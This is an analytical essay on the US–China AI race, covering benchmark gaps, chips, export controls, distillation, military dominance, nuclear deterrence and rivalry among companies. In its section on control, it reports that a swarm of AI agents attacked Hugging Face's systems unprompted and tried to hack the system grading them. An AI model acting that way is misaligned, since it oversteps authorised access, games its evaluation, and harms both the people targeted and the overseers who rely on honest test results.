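Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of ability. Every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes another index, which gives more weight to practical work such as coding. CAISI tested a second Chinese model, from Zhipu, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a result from yet another index. They give these estimates of how far Chinese models trail:

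| Chinese model | Source of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 overall, 4 in cyberattacks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, using Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
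| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | EconoTimes | 3, behind one American model |

Kimi K3 caused the greatest alarm. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in the previous six weeks.

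A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

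K3 looked closer to American models on Artificial Analysis's index because 58 per cent of it is agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 was very good at. Epoch AI's index gives more credit for hard problems, and scaling01 noted that K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model in difficult mathematics. If 2026's trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's.

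In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It scored 67 per cent on a test of long command-line tasks, up from 13 per cent for K3. It improved much less on hard academic questions, from 47 to 52 per cent, below the 61 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

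The American companies also kept improving their models. By early December, according to EconoTimes, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. That gap cannot be compared directly with K3's three-point gap in July, because Artificial Analysis had changed its scale in the meantime, and K3's own score had dropped from 57 to 44.

China is ahead in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Franzen expected K3.1 Pro to become the best of them as soon as Moonshot released its weights. In a report with the House's committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

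### Models the public has not seen

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and American companies withhold some of their best work. Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it in April but gave it only to selected partners, then released a related model, Fable 5, to the public in June. For more than three months, a comparison of public models would have understated what at least one American company could do. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they can release them sooner because they test less thoroughly for safety.

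In July, scaling01 also projected from the trend for the best Chinese models that one would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The wait may have been much shorter for one important skill, building complete cyberattack tools. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer that in September, five months after Mythos appeared, judged Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at this skill.

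The committee concluded that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months is not much less than six, and a developer that sells closed models has an interest in alarming Congress about open ones. But a lead of a few months gives defenders little time to prepare, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards.

### Chips, computing power and money

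The United States has by far its largest lead in chips, with a great deal of help from its allies. American companies design the best AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, and Dutch and Japanese firms supply much of the machinery. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, finds that TSMC's capacity to make its most advanced chips is more than 11 times the capacity of Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, to make their best chips, which are an older type.

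Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, compared Huawei's and Nvidia's chip plans in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In autumn 2025, Huawei's best AI chip was slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, and Nvidia's newest chip was about four times as powerful. Huawei planned no better chip until the end of 2027. By then, according to the companies' own plans, Nvidia's chip would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's.

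McGuire calculated that Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match the computing power of Nvidia's output. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and somewhat over 6 million chips. McGuire helped run the policy he was defending, and he assumed that each company would make only its best chip. But even if his figure is five times too high, Huawei would need more than six times as many chips as Rhodium's highest estimate. China also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and the United States has banned its sale to China.

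The lead in chips produces a lead in total computing power. Rhodium cites an Epoch AI estimate that in April 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China had 15. American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

The United States outspends China tenfold but leads by only a few months, partly because finding a method takes much more computing power than copying it, and a good deal of AI research is public. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers. Chinese companies, meanwhile, have had access to more chips than their own data centres contain, because they smuggled some and rented others abroad.

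### Electricity, people, robots and use

China leads in electricity. Rhodium Group projects that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure. Much of this would come at first from coal plants that now stand idle more than half the time. But Huawei's main AI system uses 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same computing work, so China's 280 gigawatts would do only as much work as about 110 gigawatts powering Nvidia's system. That would still match the computing power Rhodium expects the United States to have in 2030. However, China lacks the chips to use this electricity, while American companies are waiting for connections to the grid.

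Which country leads in talent depends on whether one counts researchers by where they come from or where they work. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. China's share of those working had been 11 per cent three years earlier. The United States was still ahead in 2022, largely because it attracts Chinese graduates, but its lead was shrinking quickly.

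China is far ahead in industrial robots, installing more than eight times as many as the United States in 2024. Most of these machines repeat fixed movements and contain little AI, but China also makes many of the motors, magnets and batteries that more capable robots will need.

It is hard to tell which country uses AI more. China's official internet centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, about 36 per cent of the population. Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 about 28 per cent of working-age people in the United States used AI, and little more than half that share in China. Microsoft has little data on the use of Chinese apps, so it may have undercounted Chinese users, while Chinese officials have a target to meet, which gives them a reason to overcount. American companies dominate cloud computing abroad, while Chinese open-weight models have spread widely outside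 China, including among American firms.

### Export controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would rarely grant, to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. It also restricted sales of the machines that make such chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce the chips. The rules defined an advanced chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China with slower connections, among them the H800, which calculated about as fast as the original for AI work. A year later the department changed the definition to cover these versions, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. In December 2024 the department also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory.

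In 2025 the Trump administration blocked and then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and later agreed to sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful. Opponents objected that one such approval could give Chinese developers more computing power than Huawei could make for them in a year.

All these rules restricted where chips could be sent, so a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for large amounts of such remote computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot's concern suggests that the controls have made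 a difference.

The controls have also encouraged China to replace foreign suppliers. According to Rhodium Group, sales in China by the five leading foreign makers of chipmaking machines fell by about 3 per cent a year between mid-2024 and early 2026, while sales by the top five Chinese makers grew by 36 per cent a year. Foreign firms still had about three-quarters of the market. A bill before Congress in late 2026, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing the machines that Chinese factories already own.

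### DeepSeek R1 as a test of the controls

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after more than two years of US chip export controls, and both sides of the argument cited it as proof that they were right. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, apparently because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed.

People who think the controls fail point to how little computing power DeepSeek needed. It trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 chips and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding research and the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about one-ninetieth of the computing power of Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released a month later, and gives the two models almost the same score. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because R1 reasons at length before answering and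 the version of Grok 3 that Epoch scored does not. Critics of the controls argue that Chinese engineers became more efficient because chips were scarce, and that American companies lost sales without any Chinese developer being stopped.

Those who think the controls work reply that the H800 was legal when DeepSeek could buy it, so R1 exposed a mistake in the 2022 rules that officials had already corrected. They can also quote DeepSeek's founder, who complained six months before R1's release that chip bans were his main problem. American companies can also use the efficient methods DeepSeek published, and they have many more chips to run them on.

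Later events mostly support the second group. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1, so open models did not steadily gain on closed ones after it. DeepSeek's next big model, V4, came out 15 months later and was eight months behind, but Kimi K3 then came about as close as R1 had. The controls have not kept Chinese developers away from the frontier, and anyone who expected that was wrong. But they have delayed those developers and limited how many customers they can serve, so R1 was not a sign that chips no longer mattered.

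### Training on American models' answers

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers keep up partly by distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers or uses the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Companies routinely distill their own models to make small ones that are cheap to run. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and neither sells access in China.

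The evidence that Chinese companies do it anyway is fairly strong. The House Homeland Security Committee states that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check these figures, and Anthropic gains if the US government punishes its competitors. But the small figure for DeepSeek makes the report more credible, because a company that was exaggerating would probably have attributed more exchanges to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

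It is harder to show how much the copying helps. The committee claims that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depends on it. scaling01 looked for signs of copying in the pace of progress and found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about autumn 2025. Copying could explain this, but Chinese companies could also have improved faster because it is easier to follow than to lead, or because they had tuned their models to the index's tests.

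The best evidence is a delay at Zhipu after copying became harder. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times reports that it missed the date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and that the new rule on remote computing could push the release into 2027. If losing access to copying contributed to the delay, copying must have mattered to Zhipu, but the report relies on one unnamed person. On 23 November, Zhipu still released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and said that a new design made it perform like a much larger model.

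### Whether the lead is growing or shrinking

The American lead in public models has changed little since 2023. It has mostly stayed between four and eight months, though Chinese releases have briefly cut it to less than four. It probably shrank during 2026. Using broadly the same method each time, CAISI found a gap of eight months in April and six in June, and K3 and K3.1 Pro seem to have narrowed it further.

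A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in ability if the leaders speed up. In July, scaling01 calculated that Anthropic's models were improving by 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index when Mythos Preview is included, compared with 16 for Zhipu's and 14 for Moonshot's. K3.1 Pro came out after that and may have narrowed the difference.

The American lead in computing power and spending is growing, and Huawei's own plans suggest that it will keep growing until at least the end of 2027. China's leads in electricity and robots are growing too. The American lead in talent was shrinking when MacroPolo last measured it.

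If computing power is as important as American companies believe, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen now that Washington has restricted rented chips and the companies have made copying harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* predicts that Chinese developers will suffer badly. Moonshot's releases in 2027 will be a good test. If the company keeps to its six-month schedule and its models stay within a few months of the American ones, Chinese developers will have shown that they need much less American help than Washington thinks.

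## Whether the leader could dominate everyone else

The third premise of the race claim is that the first country to build superintelligence could use it to dominate all the others permanently. If that is true, a lead of three to eight months, roughly what American AI companies had for most of 2026, would be worth a great deal, though it would not be worth much in most industries. Putin asserted the premise in 2017 and has since taken it back, but several people who run American AI companies, or used to work for them, still hold some version of it.

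The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a technological lead that, together with any other advantages, is sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in the Lowy Institute article. The United States did not meet this definition even in 1991, when it had the world's largest economy and strongest armed forces, because it could not have attacked Russia without risking its own cities. A country could become much richer and better armed by leading in AI and still fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

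The argument that AI could give one country this kind of advantage has four steps:

1. AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed it up.
2. The faster research turns a small lead into a large one.
3. The leader turns its better AI into military and economic power.
4. The leader uses that power to stop anyone from catching up.

All four steps have to hold. Someone who gave each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument a 24 per cent chance. That is still high enough to worry any government that expected to come second.

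### Three versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest version of the argument that the leader could dominate everyone else. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, he argues that AI able to do the work of AI researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in less than one. He then expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons, among other things, and to make a century of military progress in under a decade.

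In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for what a lead in military technology can do is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

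Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* bases a plan for democracies on this premise. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep the best hardware from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" regardless of one's politics. China would have little reason to accept such an offer while its companies were only months behind.

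In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that millions or billions of armed drones controlled by powerful AI "could be an unbeatable army", able to defeat any other army and follow every citizen in its own country. He compared a war between a country with such AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He was most worried about China leading, because it combines strong AI capabilities with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He argued that the stakes were too high to assume conquest was impossible, though he did not say it was certain.

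Anthropic, the company he runs, describes milder outcomes in its two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets 2028 abilities in 2029 or 2030. The United States gains customers, allies, better cyber defences and more leverage over Beijing. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China shifts the balance of power by putting them to use faster. Neither country gains a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, since China is still a great power in the good scenario and American companies still have slightly better models in the bad one.

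### Whether a small lead would grow

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research became much stronger in 2026. That September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei sells AI models, so he gains when people think they are powerful, but he used the observation to argue that companies, including his own, should slow down.

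The acceleration may not last. Aschenbrenner discusses several things that could slow it, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, the need for human researchers to do whatever AI still cannot, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He thinks none of them would be enough. Progress in 2026 supports his view, though it covers only a few months.

Faster research does not by itself lengthen a country's lead in time, but it can widen the gap in capability. Suppose China reaches every level of AI six months after the United States. If both countries speed up in the same way, China stays six months behind, but the capability gap becomes much larger because more progress happens in six months. The lead in time grows only if China cannot follow the same path at the same speed.

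The leader could come to dominate other countries if they are short of chips. Anthropic argues that a company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which let it get more out of its chips. The American lead in chips is already large and still growing. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the country with more chips will also have, in effect, more researchers. Amodei warns that this could produce a "runaway advantage".

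Espionage could erase much of the leader's advantage. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could steal the key algorithms, or the finished model, and then start its own intelligence explosion. China might even overtake the United States if it took less care over safety. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage mentions reports that hackers broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

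If research by AI were already producing a runaway American lead, the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones should have begun to grow. It had not clearly done so by December 2026. This evidence is weak because American companies use stronger models internally than they sell, so the gap between laboratories may be wider than the gap between products. Still, there is much better evidence that AI is speeding up research than that a small lead is turning into a large one.

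### Factories, armies and adoption

Better AI wins wars only once people have turned it into weapons and learned to use them. James Fearon, a political scientist who also writes in the Perry World House collection, imagines an AI that produces a brilliant design for a drone swarm. People would still have to build the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands more. Those involved want different things and know things that others do not, so a more capable AI cannot simply make these decisions for them.

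The Gulf War partly supports him. The coalition had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before its ground troops attacked. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone could not explain why the losses were so one-sided. Iraqi units had dug their tanks in badly and failed to post lookouts, which allowed skilled crews with better weapons to destroy them. An army that made fewer mistakes would probably still have been defeated, but only after inflicting much heavier losses on the coalition.

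Situational Awareness answers the problem of factories by predicting that AI will learn to run robots, which will build more robots. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and that the leader could make billions of drones. But he also says that China is better at building things, and its leads in industrial robots and electricity would matter more if the contest depended on manufacturing.

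Cyberattacks don't require new factories. Anthropic expects that a government could use a new model militarily within weeks, to find software flaws or choose targets. This is believable for hacking, because the weapon is software. Fearon grants that one side might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while, if its AI could disable the other side's communications while protecting its own.

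Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raises a broader objection in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues from economic history that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them or dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, and became the leading economy. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms used computers more widely, and Japan did not overtake the United States.

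The technologies in Ding's cases spread over decades and could not help install themselves. AI may spread much faster than electric motors did because it can train a company's staff and write the software that connects it to the company's records. Amodei accepts that adoption will take years in some places but thinks this will "merely buy us time". Anthropic's bad scenario, in which China gains by adopting slightly worse models more quickly, is closer to Ding's view. If Ding is right, building AGI first is valuable, but the country that does so can still fall behind in the long run if another country makes better use of it.

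### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

Fearon's main reason to doubt that AGI would bring dominance is that nuclear weapons let a weak country deter a much stronger one. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it can threaten to do so even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States and far fewer nuclear warheads, yet no American president could invade it without risking the loss of cities. In a conflict between nuclear powers, the weaker side may therefore prevail if it is willing to run the greater risk.

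To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Amodei adds that AI could attack the satellites that detect launches or manipulate the people who operate the weapons.

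Fearon replies that the weaker side has many cheap countermeasures. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, deploy missiles that change course at random, or move its submarines into lakes that enemy navies cannot reach. It could also smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

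His best argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to deceive them. Even a very intelligent AI would have no real data to calculate the odds from, and a small failure could kill millions of people. To dominate everyone, the leader would also have to disarm every hostile nuclear state, which for an American government means Russia and North Korea as well as China.

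This is persuasive about AI that is somewhat better than people at military planning, but less so about AI that is far better. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also point out that fear of a disarming strike, even if unfounded, could make governments quick to use their weapons in a crisis. Fearon concedes part of this. He expects states to respond to any threat to their deterrent by developing new weapons, which will bring their own dangers.

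Amodei also worries that a country might be taken over through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Fearon finds it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. He thinks AI propaganda is more likely to leave people divided and distrustful.

Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a country cares about. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war over, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore decide a war over Taiwan, even though neither the United States nor China could be conquered.

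### The American monopoly on the atomic bomb

Experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence to that of the atomic bomb, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The years after the bomb was built are a more useful part of that comparison than the race to build it. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

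The United States did not dominate other countries while it was the only one with nuclear weapons. During that time, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for nearly eleven months, and Mao's armies won most of China. The American monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it.

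The United States got so little from its nuclear monopoly partly because it had few bombs, only 13 in July 1947, and partly because President Truman was unwilling to start another world war. A country with superintelligence might not face the same shortage, since it could run as many copies as it had chips for. An AI model can also help to design its successor, which an atomic bomb could not do. These differences could make AI more decisive than the bomb. But the lead the United States had in 1945 lasted at least twice as long as the one Anthropic hopes for in 2028.

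### Whether the leader would control its own AI

All of this assumes that the leader would control its own AI. Rendall and colleagues question that assumption, citing a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or more.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. Faster AI development makes it more plausible that the leader could dominate everyone else, but also that it could lose control of its AI, because people have less time to find and fix such behaviour.

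Even a leader that kept control of its AI might misuse it. Fearon argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with that much power. Amodei shares some of this concern, and lists democracies and AI companies, including by implication his own, among those who might use AI to seize power.

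### What a six-month lead would be worth

The military value of a six-month lead depends on how quickly weapons improve once a country has superintelligence. Suppose that a country without it makes one year of military progress every year, and a country with it makes *m* years of progress every year. If a rival gets superintelligence *L* years after the leader, it will trail in military technology by

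gap = (*m* − 1) × *L*

years of ordinary progress. The 1 is there because the rival also makes some progress while it waits. Once both countries have superintelligence, they improve at the same rate and the gap stays the same.

| Years of military progress per year | Gap after a 6-month lead | Gap after a 12-month lead | Gap after a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
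| 10 | 4.5 years | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20 | 9.5 years | 19 years | 38 years |
| 41 | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade (the second row). At that rate, a six-month lead would put the leader four and a half years ahead in military technology. That would be useful in a war, but it is less than a quarter of the 20-year gap at the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range for the Gulf War. To gain a 20-year advantage, the leader would have to be the only one with superintelligence for about 27 months, slightly longer than the 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's range. For six months to be enough, military technology would have to advance 41 times as fast as normal.

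The table compares designs, which take time to become weapons. If both countries need a year to build and deploy a new kind of drone, the leader has to protect its six-month lead for that whole year before it can use the drones. It then has six months to win before the rival's drones arrive. The Gulf War lasted nearly seven months from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait to the ceasefire, and the coalition fought it largely with weapons it already owned.

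A six-month lead could matter in hacking even if progress were much slower, because deployment takes days or weeks. The leader could steal secrets, or cut an enemy's communications at the start of a war. But the victim can repair its systems, so the leader would need other forces ready to exploit the damage.

The leader would also need time to make its AI safe. Situational Awareness suggests that this might require a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which would use up a six-month lead.

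## Whether the contest is between countries, and whether one side's gain is the other's loss

A six-month lead is probably too short for a country to dominate its rivals, but six months is a long time in the AI business. If one of the leading American companies stopped improving its models for that long, other American companies would probably overtake it before any Chinese one did. This matters for the race claim's fourth premise, that the parties are nations with opposed interests. The premise fails if companies are the main competitors, and it is weaker if the two countries also share some interests.

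### The rivalry among American companies

The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were almost equally good in July 2026, and the two companies compete hardest for customers. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Three years later, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared one at OpenAI and postponed its advertising plans so that staff could work on ChatGPT.

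The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 32 per cent of the business market for language models, OpenAI 25, Google 20 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1. Menlo has a large stake in Anthropic, so its ranking of the top companies deserves some caution. It also estimated that OpenAI had held half the market at the end of 2023, which would mean that OpenAI had since lost about half its share, hardly any of it to Chinese companies.

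The companies also compete for staff and investors. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta was offering his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told his staff that Altman was exaggerating, but Meta hired several OpenAI researchers that summer, including one of the creators of ChatGPT. When OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to back five rival companies, none of them Chinese, according to Reuters. The five included Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

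Executives feel pressure from both Chinese and American competitors. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman each said that their companies would slow down. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, while Altman wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Altman had earlier cited Chinese competition too, telling CNBC in August 2025 that OpenAI had released open-weight models partly because the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese ones.

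Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are largely right that American companies are racing each other to AGI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still have most of their present reasons to hurry if every Chinese laboratory closed. If only one of them were developing frontier models, it would be some months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and could take more time. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are less right about cheap open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead.

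### What the two governments do

Governments are still parties to the contest because they can do things that no company can. The US Commerce Department, for example, can stop Alibaba from buying Nvidia's chips. China's government has also steered its companies away from American chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

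Both states also spend money. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. That November the Financial Times reported that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

China restricts the movement of people in AI more than the United States does. It has advised AI leaders to avoid the United States, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that it had barred two founders of Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta. An American founder who wants to sell a company abroad may also face a government review, but can normally still leave the country.

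Military contracts tie American companies to their government, though less firmly. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following February it moved to cut Anthropic off because the company would not let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The government's dispute with a leading American AI company, and a domestic competitor's decision to take the business, suggest that they were not acting as a national team.

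Companies mostly compete to build and sell the best model, while governments compete over chips, weapons and influence abroad. The two contests affect each other, since a company with fewer chips builds weaker models. But companies can be happy to use AI from a country their own government is hostile to.

### American companies that build on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The companies found the models cheap, easy to customise and effective. According to The Record, the chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

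Two of these companies had already publicly discussed using Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service assistant relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

It is hard to say which country wins when Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model. Airbnb gets cheaper customer service. Alibaba earns nothing directly when a company downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers, although it gains a reputation and more developers who know its tools. The clearest losers are American companies that would have liked to sell Airbnb a closed model. So both the largest gain and the largest loss may be in the United States.

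The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. Some evidence supports their worry. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time when requests mentioned nothing political, and 27 per cent of the time when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely to be a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage, but flawed code is dangerous either way. A company that runs the model on its own servers at least avoids sending its customers' data to China.

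The chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Airbnb could still use Qwen for booking problems, where a hidden flaw would do limited damage. These measures fit the risk better than treating every download of a Chinese model as a gain for China.

### Stakes in which one side's gain is largely the other's loss

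*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs article, describes a growing sense in Washington, Beijing and company boardrooms that technology competition is zero-sum. It adds that none of the competitors has a clear idea of what winning would look like. Whether the contest is zero-sum depends on which prize is meant.

Military advantage comes closest to being a gain for one side and a loss for the other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence among the weapons that advanced AI might make possible. If either the United States or China gained such defences, the other would be much less safe.

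Market share is zero-sum because the shares always add up to 100 per cent. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Chinese chipmakers took over much of that business. But a company can lose share and still grow. A company with 60 per cent of a market of 100 million users has 60 million users. If its share falls to 50 per cent while the market grows to 150 million, it has 75 million. Politicians who talk about winning the AI market often mean share, but shareholders and workers usually care more about sales.

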